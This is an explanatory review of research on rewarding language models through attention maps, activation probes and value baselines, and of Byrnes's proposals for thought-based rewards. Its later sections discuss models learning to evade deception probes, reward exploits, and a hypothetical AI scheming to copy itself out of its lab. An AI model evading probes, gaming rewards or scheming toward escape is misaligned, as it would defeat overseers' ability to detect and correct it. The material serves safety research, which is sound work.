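Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, train the attention weights directly. They work with models that answer questions about images and videos, where a wrong answer may come from giving too little weight to the relevant part of the picture. For each token $t$ of an answer, they average the last layer's attention over all heads. This gives a distribution $p^t_\theta$ over the earlier tokens, including those that represent the image. Training minimises

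$$L_{\text{attn}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\hat A_t \, D\!\left(p^t_\theta \,\|\, p^t_{\text{old}}\right)\right]$$

alongside the usual GRPO objective. Here $\hat A_t$ is the answer's advantage and $p^t_{\text{old}}$ is the attention distribution of the model that wrote it. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows, up to a limit, as they separate.

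Suppose a token originally split its attention between two image patches 0.8 to 0.2, and training has since changed the split to 0.6 to 0.4. The divergence is about 0.024. If the answer was correct, with an advantage of 1.73, the loss is 0.042, and training can lower it by moving the attention back towards the original split. If the answer was wrong, with an advantage of −0.58, the loss is −0.014, and training lowers it by moving the attention further from the original split.

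The loss is therefore weaker than an ordinary policy gradient, which makes the tokens of a good answer more likely. It only holds attention near its old pattern when the advantage is positive, and when the advantage is negative it pushes attention away from that pattern without specifying a better one. On the first update after the model writes an answer, the new and old distributions are identical and the gradient of $D$ is zero, so the attention loss has no effect until other parts of the objective have changed the model's parameters.

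The results are nevertheless fairly consistent. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method scored higher than GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and on six of seven video benchmarks. On V*, which tests whether a model can find small details in large images, the score rose from 68.6 to 73.3. (The text of the paper gives a gain of 5.8 points, but its table gives 4.7.)

GRPO had lowered the model's scores on six of the eight image benchmarks. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from keeping attention close to its earlier pattern. A version that used the same positive advantage for every answer, right or wrong, would test this. If that version did as well, the model would have learned nothing from the reward about where to attend.

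Li, Qu and colleagues also trained the model to copy a larger model's attention, which does provide a specific target. Adding this to ordinary imitation of the larger model's outputs improved seven of the eight image scores.

### A reward model for attention maps

*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to score attention. This network, the Attention Process Reward Model (APRM), has about 46 million parameters. For each answer, it takes the language model's final-layer hidden states (a list of numbers for each token) and a single attention map, averaged over all heads in the last few layers. APRM groups the tokens into 64 learned "concepts", uses the attention map to compute how strongly the concepts are connected, and produces one score $s$ for the whole answer.

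To train it, Han and colleagues have the language model answer each problem several times and check the final answers. For a correct answer with score $s^+$ and a wrong answer to the same problem with score $s^-$, the ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\left(0,\; 0.2 - (s^+ - s^-)\right)$$

If the scores are 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the correct answer leads by 0.2.

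The counterfactual loss is meant to make APRM use the attention map. The researchers take a correct answer with hidden states $H$ and attention map $A$, then distort the map by dropping tokens, rearranging them or adding noise. If $\tilde A$ is the distorted map, the loss is

$$L_{\text{cf}} = \max\left(0,\; 0.2 - \left[s(H, A) - s(H, \tilde A)\right]\right)$$

APRM therefore learns to score the real map above the distorted one, though this loss has only one-twentieth the weight of the ranking loss.

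During reinforcement learning, each answer's advantage becomes

$$\hat A_i + \beta\left(s_i - \bar s\right)$$

where $\bar s$ is the group's average score. Suppose one answer in four is correct, the scores are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.3:

| Answer | Original advantage | APRM score minus average | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.73 | 0.4 | 1.85 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | 0.1 | −0.55 |
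| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.2 | −0.64 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.3 | −0.67 |

The three wrong answers now differ slightly. But every token in an answer still gets the same addition, so despite its name APRM doesn't identify which steps of the reasoning were good. The procedure leaves the score out when the final answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

Training changes the language model's attention, so a scorer trained on old attention maps becomes unreliable. Han and colleagues therefore retrain APRM periodically on new answers. This should also limit how long the model can exploit a flaw in one version of the scorer. But every version learns from the same final-answer check, so a wrong answer that passes will count as a good example each time.

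### How large the gains are

Han and colleagues report an average gain of 2.88 percentage points in pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight answers is correct. It is the average of five comparisons, covering three training methods and two sizes of Qwen3 model. They also report avg@8, the share of all eight answers that are correct. Averaging their five comparisons for each benchmark gives:

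| Benchmark | Problems | Gain in pass@8 | Gain in avg@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| AMC | 40 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 2.9 | 0.8 |

On AIME 2025, the gain was 6.67 points (two of the thirty problems) in four of the comparisons and 3.33 points (one problem) in the other. Each benchmark counts equally in the average, so the 70 problems in the two smallest sets contribute more than three quarters of the headline gain. Adding APRM lowered some avg@8 scores. For the larger model trained with GRPO, the score fell by 0.9 points on AMC and 0.2 on OlympiadBench.

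The researchers' tests of $\beta$ suggest how much these figures vary by chance. With $\beta$ set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the smaller model solved 8, 5, 8, 7 and 6 AIME problems respectively in at least one of eight attempts. Without APRM it solved 6. There is no obvious reason why 0.2 should do so much worse than 0.1 and 0.3.

In a separate programming experiment, the method raised pass@8 from 53.4% to 56.4% and avg@8 from 37.8% to 39.4%. This makes it less likely that the maths results are entirely noise, but repeated runs with different random seeds would be more convincing.

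### Does APRM use the attention map?

Han and colleagues tested this by shuffling the attention maps while leaving the hidden states alone. They measured ranking accuracy, which is how often APRM scores a correct answer above a wrong one:

| Scorer | Real attention | Shuffled attention |
|---|---|---|
| APRM for the smaller model | 78.55% | 62.54% |
| The same, without the counterfactual loss | 76.43% | 76.16% |
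| APRM for the larger model | 85.33% | 75.72% |

The first and third rows show that the finished scorer depends on attention. In the middle row, a scorer trained only to tell correct answers from wrong ones made almost no use of the attention map and still did nearly as well. So APRM's sensitivity to shuffling comes mainly from a loss that penalises it for not responding to distorted maps, including rearranged ones.

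Even the two-point advantage from the counterfactual loss is uncertain. Changing the number of concepts or layers in APRM lowered its accuracy to between 72% and 74%, whether the change made the scorer larger or smaller. The published design scored well above all these variants, so its result may partly reflect a lucky training run.

Another comparison more strongly supports using attention. On a newer Qwen model, APRM ranked 91.9% of maths pairs correctly, while a network of similar size that used only the hidden states ranked 84.4%. But the hidden-state network also lacked APRM's way of grouping tokens into concepts, which could explain some of the difference.

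### Is there more in the attention than in the text?

APRM's labels come from final answers, so it essentially predicts correctness. It can still add information to a pass-or-fail reward, because it can give different scores to two correct answers or two wrong ones. Han and colleagues tested whether these differences reflect the quality of the reasoning. They used another language model, GLM-5.1, to rate the reasoning in 1,200 answers from each Qwen model. Among correct answers, APRM's scores correlated with the ratings of overall quality at 0.40 and 0.36. Adding the score to a statistical model that already included the problem, correctness and length explained about two percentage points more of the variation in ratings.

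The score therefore reflects more than the outcome. But GLM-5.1's ratings were based only on the text, the reference answer and whether the final answer was correct. They can show that APRM detects good writing and sound steps in the text, but not that it detects good thinking that the text doesn't show.

The paper's argument for looking beyond the text begins with the proposition that two different attention matrices, $A$ and $A'$, can give exactly the same output if the text is long enough compared with the size of the value vectors. In that case $AV = A'V$, where the rows of $V$ are the value vectors. For example, if three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3, attention weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Han and colleagues conclude that different internal processes can produce the same text and earn the same reward.

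The mathematics is right, but it supports almost the opposite conclusion. The rest of the network receives only the head's output, so if $A$ and $A'$ give the same output on a text, every later layer and the next token's probabilities are the same too. A reward that prefers one to the other is then rewarding a difference that can't affect what the model does on that text. The difference could matter on another text, where the network weights that produced $A$ and $A'$ might produce different outputs, but the proposition doesn't address this.

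A more basic difficulty is that APRM always gives identical answers in a GRPO group identical scores. The only randomness in writing an answer is in the choice of tokens, so running the same text through the same network gives the same hidden states and attention maps, apart from rounding errors. Two different models can produce the same text through different processes, but GRPO compares answers from one model, so identical answers within a group come from the same process.

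The second proposition states that internal signals provide information about the quality of reasoning beyond the existing reward signals. The proof shows only that the extra information can't be negative, and that it is positive if the internal signals still predict quality once the other variables are known. The GLM-5.1 ratings support that condition when the other variables are correctness and length, but not when they include the full text. A more defensible, practical argument for APRM is that the attention map may make useful properties of an answer easier for a small scorer to detect than the words alone would, with much less compute than having a large model read every answer.

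### Whether attention explains behaviour

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. That year, Jain and Wallace found that they could often change a model's attention weights with little effect on its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this doesn't rule out attention as a partial explanation. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that these studies mostly concerned models that classify text, not models that write it. Huang and colleagues consider the question open and don't assume that attention is interpretable.

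A model's attention to a passage is not good evidence that the model uses it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared attention to written reasoning with attention to a shuffled version of the same reasoning. Shuffling made little difference in a small Qwen model, which suggests that its attention depended mainly on the reasoning's position in the text. A larger Qwen model's attention did depend on the content, even when the reasoning had no real effect on the model's answer.

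*COMPASS* (2026) reports that a model's correctness can be read from many attention heads, but that only a few carry this information through to the output. APRM averages all the heads in its chosen layers, so its input may come mostly from heads that have little influence on the answer.

To show that rewarding attention improves reasoning, researchers would have to repeat the reinforcement learning with scorers that lack the real attention map. One scorer could use only hidden states and another only the text, with the same labels and similar numbers of parameters. Han and colleagues compared the ranking accuracy of such scorers, but a scorer that ranks answers better won't necessarily train a better model. As with confidence rewards, the comparison should also include a random score and models from several families.

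If the real map still led to better results, researchers would need to test whether the change in attention caused them. *Attention Degradation* describes a suitable kind of test, which redistributes a model's attention and confirms that 16% to 24% of it has moved before checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers could similarly give the trained model its old attention patterns while leaving everything else unchanged. If its accuracy on new problems fell back towards the original level, this would show that the improvement depends on where the model attends.

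## Hidden activations: rewards read from a model's internal features

APRM takes much of its information from the language model's hidden states. Researchers can also train a probe, a small model that predicts one property from the hidden states without using attention maps.

Rewards read from activations are most useful for goals that no program can check. A unit test can't check whether a biography is accurate, and having a large model look up every claim is slow and expensive. If a model's activations differ when it is making something up, a probe could supply the reward at a much lower cost.

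Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tried this with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They wanted it to make fewer false claims (hallucinations) and to correct the ones it did make. In *Features as Rewards*, they call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), where a feature is a concept that a network represents in its activations.

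### From a false claim to a reward

RLFR uses four probes:

| Probe | What it estimates | What the estimate is for |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Which tokens belong to the same checkable claim | Finding claims in a long answer |
| Classification | The probability that a claim is false | Deciding when the model should reconsider |
| Retraction | The probability that a retraction deals properly with a false claim | Rewarding retractions |
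| Correction | The probability that a correction replaces a false claim with a true one | Rewarding corrections |

The researchers had Gemma answer about 20,000 prompts from LongFact++, which ask for long, factual answers on subjects like medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the checkable claims and searched the web to label each one as supported or not. It also judged Gemma's attempts to correct itself. The researchers then trained the probes to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's activations. On new data, the classification probe scored a random false claim above a random supported one 94% of the time. The equivalent figure for each of the two reward probes was 88%.

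In one of the paper's examples, Gemma writes that the young Grace Kelly staged amateur plays at a family estate called "Kylemore Manor". The classification probe flags the name. In a separate prompt, the model has to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and then write a response. It writes that there was no such estate and that Kelly trained at an academy in New York. The correction probe scores this response, and the reward is

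$$r = r_{\text{legible}} \times r_{\text{on topic}} \times p_{\text{probe}}$$

The original Gemma judges the first two factors by reading the text. The three factors are multiplied, so a high probe score can't make up for an illegible response. Retracting a claim is easier than finding the right replacement, so the training procedure also steers the model towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

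During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text that the learning model has written, and the reward probes read the copy's activations rather than the learning model's. The learning model therefore can't raise its reward by representing a false claim differently inside its own network, only by writing something different.

Any two models that write the same response to the same claim get the same reward, because the frozen copy and the probes don't change. By the distinction in the first section, the reward is therefore outcome-based, even though it is computed from a neural network's activations. It resembles an ordinary reward model, which is often a language model with a small scoring layer on top. The main difference is that only the probes are trained on the labels. Prasad and colleagues argue that such a simple scorer has fewer ways to fit the labels and then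 fail on new text.

Misleading text can still inflate the reward when the scorer is frozen. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy to score self-certainty, their model learned to raise its score by appending a problem it had already solved. RLFR's checks for legibility and relevance are meant to prevent this kind of exploit.

### What the 58% measures

Prasad and colleagues report that their method reduced hallucinations by 58%. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article with the same title as the paper, they measured this on 999 prompts kept out of training. The figure applies when the probes keep running while the model writes, not when the trained model answers without them. Each time the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 responses. The software picks the more common action among these, retracting or correcting, and then the response with the highest probe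 score. It inserts that response into the answer, and the model continues from there.

The following table divides up the reduction, in percentage points of the original model's hallucinations:

| Setup | Fewer false claims from the model alone | Fewer after an inserted response | False claims put right, minus new ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with probes and inserted responses | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
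| Trained model, responses kept separate | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained model, responses inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 responses | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

The trained model made 10% fewer false claims than the original when run without the probes. Adding the probes to the original model reduced false claims by 31%, more than half of the headline figure. Using the trained model with the probes raised the reduction to 57%, and choosing among 32 responses added about one percentage point.

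Most of the benefit comes from the text that follows an inserted response. A model that has just withdrawn an invented study is less likely to go on to describe the study's findings. The insertions may also make the model more cautious in general. They lowered the average number of checkable claims in an answer from 63.6 to 59.1, whereas training alone left it at 63.4.

The probes still flagged only 56% of the false claims that the trained model made, and about 15% of the claims they flagged were supported. Of the false claims they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. It therefore corrected or retracted about 32% of all its false claims. The net reduction was smaller, about 23% (13 of the 55 points that remained after the other two effects), presumably because some responses added new false claims.

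Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final test. If it wrongly marks some obscure but true claims as false, the probes will learn the same mistake and the test won't reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand to limit this problem, but a test with independent graders would be more convincing.

Training had few visible side effects. The largest drop across ten standard benchmarks was from 69.2 to 67.2, on a test of general knowledge. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers, it picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. In rare cases, repeated insertions caused the rest of an answer to break down.

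The method's clearest advantage is its lower cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and they estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. They still needed Gemini to label the probes' training data.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the probes detect something that Gemma can't express in words. The untrained model wrote 256 responses to each false claim, and the researchers chose which to use based on either the probes or Gemma's own written ratings from 1 to 10. Responses chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. They conclude that Gemma's activations rank the responses better than its written ratings do. But the probes were trained on thousands of labels based on web searches, while Gemma received only an instruction. Training Gemma to write ratings using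 the same labels would show how much of the difference comes from the labels rather than the activations.

### A robot's internal reward

A signal that predicts success doesn't always produce success when an agent pursues it. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports such a case with Octo-Base, a robot-control model, in a simulator.

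The researchers read the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot some were associated with success. The researchers turned these features into a reward. They didn't retrain the robot's model. Instead, they generated several candidate sequences of actions and chose the one with the highest internal reward. This raised the internal reward far above what random choices earned, but it didn't help the robot:

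| How the robot chose its actions | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Octo's normal procedure | 4 of 4 |
| The researchers' own sampling procedure | 3 of 4 |
| Highest internal reward | 1 of 4 |
| Random action sequences | 1 of 4 |
| Highest reward from randomly chosen features | 1 of 4 |

Four episodes are too few to measure a success rate. The fall from four successes to one also can't be attributed to the chosen features, since random choices did equally badly. The experiment shows only that selecting for these features had no apparent benefit, even though the selection worked as intended.

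A feature can accompany success without helping to cause it. For example, a feature might be active whenever the gripper closes, which happens every time the robot successfully picks something up. A robot that maximises this feature might close its gripper before it reaches the object. RLFR's probes are less exposed to this problem because they were trained on labelled examples of good and bad corrections, whereas the robot's features were only associated with the outcome.

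### Reading a value estimate without rewarding it

A designer can also use hidden states without changing what the model is rewarded for. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, use a probe to predict how likely a model is to solve a problem and subtract this prediction from the reward as a baseline. The reward still comes from an automatic check of the answer.

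The first section stated that a baseline leaves the average direction of learning unchanged if it doesn't depend on the action taken. For a language model, the action is the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The baseline $b(x)$ contributes this to the expected gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

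$$= b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Making one answer more likely therefore makes others less likely, so the baseline's contributions cancel.

Choi and colleagues' probe takes as input the hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of the model's reasoning, along with measures of the model's uncertainty. Its prediction therefore depends on the answer, and the proof no longer applies if the researchers subtract the prediction from that same answer's reward. In the extreme case, if the probe identified every correct answer, the baseline would be 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The reward minus the baseline would then always be 0, and the model would learn nothing.

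To avoid this, Choi and colleagues have the model write two independent answers to each prompt and use the probe's prediction from each answer as the baseline for the other. Suppose the first answer is right and the second is wrong, and the probe predicts 0.5 from the first and 0.4 from the second. The right answer's advantage is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the wrong answer's is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. They also train the probe to predict the reward of one answer from the other, so it learns to predict how hard the problem is for the model rather than whether a particular answer is right.

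They call the method POISE. Its main benefit is that it needs only two answers per prompt. If a developer can afford 64 answers per update, GRPO with eight answers per prompt covers 8 prompts, while POISE covers 32. With $B$ answers in total and $m$ per prompt, the variance of the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variation among answers to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ the variation between prompts. Going from eight answers per prompt to two cuts the second term by three quarters, provided that the baseline is equally good.

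The average scores on 17 benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, programming and science, were:

| Baseline | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| The other answer's reward | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| Group mean (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Probe's prediction (POISE) | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

The second and fourth rows use the same number of answers, so the gain of about 1.6 points between them comes from the better baseline. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, the other answer's reward is always 0 or 1, while a good probe predicts a value close to 0.6.

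A separate experiment on maths problems shows why the baseline has to come from the other answer. POISE scored 50.1, but a version that took each baseline from the answer's own hidden states scored 40.7. That version also generated one answer per prompt instead of two. This can't explain much of the drop, because another one-answer version, with a probe that read only the prompt, scored 47.5. PPO with a full-sized critic scored 49.3.

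Training this way gives a model no incentive to disguise its hidden states, because changing the probe's prediction doesn't raise its average reward. This is exactly true only for the plain policy gradient. Choi and colleagues use clipped updates, so a poor baseline could still somewhat affect what the model learns.

### Whether to train on internals at all

Goodfire's work revived an argument about whether developers should use a model's internals in training. Steven Byrnes quotes two of the best-known objections in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (the study of what happens inside a network). In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability methods "the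 Most Forbidden Technique".

Suppose that a probe detects deception and that training penalises the model whenever the probe's score is high. The model can lower the penalty by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way the probe doesn't detect. In the second case, the probe's low scores are misleading, so the developer loses both a useful reward and a way to find out whether the model is deceptive. Mowshowitz therefore advises developers to train only on a model's final output and to keep every method of inspecting its reasoning for audits. Byrnes agrees about straightforward training of language models, but thinks a system that learned its beliefs and its desires separately might avoid the problem.

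Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to critics of this work in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He points out that all training optimises some stand-in for what the developer wants. The current convention is that developers may train on a model's behaviour but not on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. He thinks whether to allow it depends on facts nobody has established yet.

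He also thinks developers might be able to use a model's internals to specify things that its behaviour can't reveal, such as whether it behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. A reward based only on output is the same in both cases.

The risk depends partly on where the probe enters training. Let $p(h_\theta)$ be the probe's score for misconduct, where $h_\theta$ stands for the model's activations. If the developer adds $\lambda p(h_\theta)$ to the training loss, the gradient includes

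$$\lambda\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_\theta}\,\frac{\partial h_\theta}{\partial \theta}$$

This gives the direction in which to change the model's activations so that the probe's score falls, even if the text stays exactly the same. If the developer subtracts $\lambda p$ from the reward instead, the update for an answer $y$ is

$$\left(r - \lambda p - b\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

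The probe's score is now just a number that makes the whole answer more or less likely. Suppose two answers each earn a task reward of 1, the probe scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 1. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0.9, so training favours the second answer, whether it is honest or contains misconduct that the probe missed. The gradient carries no information about how to fool the probe, but training will reinforce a way of fooling it if the model happens to produce one.

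Nanda is less worried about putting a probe in the reward than in the loss, though he says that putting it in the reward could still break the probe. A commenter on his post guessed the opposite, that a probe in the loss would probably teach the model to evade only that probe, while a probe in the reward might teach it to evade others as well. In experiments, models trained against probes have sometimes learned to evade them and sometimes learned the behaviour the researchers wanted.

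RLFR uses its probes in the reward and runs them on a frozen copy of the model, and both are the more cautious choice. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's, though the researchers checked this in only one run. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the probes are still useful for monitoring after training. Prasad and colleagues are more guarded in the paper, where they say further training might change the result.

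Hallucination is also a fairly easy case. Nanda argues that training tends to find the easiest way to score well, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. A model that doesn't know a fact can simply withdraw its claim, and RLFR rewards it for doing so. But if a model can get more reward by cheating on a programming task than by solving it, honesty reduces its reward, and fooling the probe may be easier than learning to be honest. The success of RLFR is therefore weak evidence that a probe for deception would stay reliable when used as a training reward.

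Nanda is more concerned about developers who regularly retrain their probes during training. A model that learns to evade one fixed probe may still be readable by a new one. If the developer keeps replacing the probe, training may eventually favour activations that no probe can read. Han and colleagues retrain APRM in this way, although it is meant to detect correct answers, not misconduct. Nanda admits that retraining would probably also make the method more effective, so developers may be tempted to do it.

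His critics replied in the comments that training on internals differs from training on behaviour because a developer needs some detector that training hasn't touched. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one who has also trained on the chain of thought can still check the activations, but after training on the activations there is nothing deeper left to check. One critic also expected AI companies to adopt any method that seemed to work unless someone had already shown that it hid misconduct, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the method.

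Nanda answered that training against a probe might break only some ways of reading a model's internals. A simple probe might fail while a more complex one still works, and training against a probe for one concept might leave probes for other concepts intact. He also doubts that auditors have much to lose yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector for language models. He wants researchers to settle several questions, including whether they can still train a new probe that works on a model after training that model against a frozen probe.

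## Compassion: Byrnes's proposal to reward thoughts

Goodfire uses probes to evaluate what a language model writes. Steven Byrnes instead wants a reward that depends on what an agent is thinking, much as a person can feel bad just from believing that a friend is in pain.

Byrnes's argument in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) is mainly about "brain-like" artificial general intelligence, which nobody has built yet. By this he means AI that can invent technologies and run complex projects by using learning methods similar to the brain's. He expects it to be an actor-critic agent that plans with a learned model of the world. He thinks today's language models are different because they get most of their abilities from imitating human text, but that the argument would also apply to future language models if nearly all of their competence came from reinforcement learning.

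### The argument in six steps

Byrnes's "behaviorist" rewards are essentially outcome-based rewards, which depend only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from a school of psychology that studied behaviour and disregarded thoughts and feelings. A curiosity bonus is not behaviorist. The argument runs as follows:

1. A behaviorist reward function can penalise a lie only if something detects the lie. A penalty for lying is therefore the same as a penalty for getting caught lying.
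2. No monitoring is perfect, so the agent will sometimes break a rule during training, escape detection and earn more reward.
3. A capable agent learns to follow the rules except when it can get away with breaking them. The exception isn't too complicated to learn. A game-playing program can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.
4. The habit spreads from small offences to serious ones. Byrnes's main example is an AI that would like to smuggle a copy of itself out of the lab, since a copy with money and computers could help it with almost any goal. Until it had the chance, it would pretend to cooperate, which he calls scheming.
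5. Human compassion responds to what a person believes, even about someone far away whom they will never meet.
6. A reward can therefore depend on thoughts, and researchers should find out whether such a reward could make an AI care about people when nobody is watching.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the first three steps. Suppose an agent gains 1 point by lying and loses 10 if someone detects the lie. If the probability of detection is $q$, the lie is worth $1 - 10q$ on average. That is −4 when $q = 0.5$ and 0.9 when $q = 0.01$, so an agent that can tell the two situations apart does best by lying only when $q = 0.01$. Raising the penalty to 1,000 makes that lie worth −9, but a lie with $q = 0.0001$ is still worth 0.9.

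Developers could set honeypots, which are traps that seem to give the AI a safe opportunity to misbehave. Byrnes recommends them as a check but doesn't expect them to change what the AI wants. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes. If a riot later leaves the gates open and the guards dead, the prisoner will still leave. An AI that falls for a honeypot would learn to recognise traps but would still like the idea of breaking rules undetected.

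The comparison with a prisoner assumes part of what it is meant to show. A prisoner wants freedom for reasons that the punishments don't affect, whereas the AI's desires come from the same training that includes the honeypots. Byrnes needs his second step, that the AI has already been rewarded for some rule-breaking, to explain why it would want to escape.

For the fifth step, *Reward Function Design* uses a thought experiment. An all-powerful being called Omega offers Byrnes a series of deals that harm aliens so distant that no signal from them could ever reach him. On the first day, one alien would get a speck of dust in its eye and 100,000 people would be spared HIV, so he accepts. By the tenth day, a planet of happy aliens would be destroyed and his spouse would get a small bubble tea. He refuses, although nobody would ever know, because thinking about the aliens' suffering is itself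 unpleasant. An AI with a behaviorist reward would not have this reason to refuse.

### A spider that is out of sight

A brain's reward function can respond to a thought only if something detects that thought. Evolution can build in a crude detector for things the senses pick up, such as the sight of a large spider, but not for the belief that a spider is behind the sofa, because people learn such beliefs during their lives and each brain may store them differently.

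Byrnes's *Social drives 1* considers two ways the fear could spread from the sight of a spider to the belief that one is nearby. In the first, only the agent's value estimates generalise. Suppose seeing a spider gives a reward of −1, and the agent initially gives "there's a spider behind the sofa" a value of −0.8 because the two situations are so similar. No spider is in view, so the actual reward is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate goes to −0.4, then −0.2, then −0.1, and the agent soon learns that it can avoid the negative reward by closing its eyes.

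In the second, which Byrnes calls generalization upstream of the reward, a learned detector helps compute the reward itself. If the detector responds to the thought of a hidden spider with a reward of −0.8, the value estimate stays at −0.8 because the agent receives that reward each time it has the thought.

The detector must not unlearn its response to the thought either. *Reward Function Design* explains how this might work for compassion. Inborn rules in the brainstem recognise faces, voices and human touch. When they detect a person, a second, learned detector updates using whatever is active in the brain. When nobody is there, its learning rate drops to zero, but it still responds to thoughts of people and triggers rewards.

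One way to write the rule is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, m\left(y - D_w(h)\right)\nabla_w D_w(h)$$

Here $h$ is the brain's present activity, $D_w(h)$ is the learned detector's output, $y$ is the signal from the inborn rules, and $m$ is 1 when those rules detect a person and 0 otherwise. The reward uses $D_w(h)$ whether or not the rules detect a person.

Taken literally, this rule trains the detector only when a person is present, so $y$ is always 1 during learning and a detector that responds to everything would fit the data perfectly. The detector also needs examples without people. But if those include moments when someone is thinking about an absent friend, it will learn not to respond to such thoughts, so a designer would have to decide which examples to include. Byrnes says that his account is oversimplified.

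### Separate updates for beliefs and desires

A reward computed from thoughts seems open to Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's objection to training on a model's internals. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids the most obvious form of this problem by updating beliefs and desires separately, as he explains in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026).

In his simplified model, beliefs are a list of activations $h$, and desires are a list of weights $w$ that turn any thought or plan into a score:

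$$\text{score} = w \cdot h$$

Errors in predicting the world update the system that produces $h$, while rewards update only $w$. A detector can therefore change the reward based on $h$ without directly training $h$ to mislead the detector. For example, if the detector penalises a plan to deceive someone, the agent comes to dislike the plan, but its idea of deception stays the same because it still needs that idea to predict what people will do.

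Language models have no such division, so even when a probe is used only to compute the reward, training can change the parameters that produce the activations it reads.

Byrnes originally claimed that the detector creates no gradient that directly undermines its own accuracy. On 13 February 2026, a week after publishing the post, he added a correction that called this oversimplified. Suppose an agent has three plans:

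| Plan | Task reward | Detector's penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive in a way the detector recognises | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Deceive in a way the detector misses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Be honest | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The numbers are illustrative. An agent that never thinks of the second plan will settle on honesty. But if it tries the second plan, the reward of 1 will make it more likely to do so again. Byrnes adds that partly evading the detector might also earn some reward, which could lead the agent to full evasion in small steps.

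He still considers this safer than training a language model in the same way, since the reward can't directly create an undetectable plan that isn't already among the agent's beliefs. That protection seems weakest for brain-like AI, which worries him most. He expects such AI to be dangerous because it can invent unusual plans that work the first time, and an agent with that ability is more likely than most to think of an undetectable plan by itself.

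Desires can also affect beliefs indirectly, by influencing what the agent pays attention to. *Social drives 1* describes how this happens with compassion. Suppose a person loses 5 points by thinking about a friend's suffering, but only 2 by helping, which ends the suffering. Helping is better than continuing to watch, but the person loses nothing by looking away. People can also convince themselves that the friend is fine, unimportant or an enemy, or they can stop seeing the friend as a person.

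Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to suffering. He explains it partly by a second social reward, for imagining that others approve. If being helpful earns 3 points of imagined approval, helping earns 1 point in total, which is more than looking away earns. Anxiety can also keep a person's attention on something unpleasant. A designer who copied only the compassion reward might therefore build an agent that avoids learning about the harm it does.

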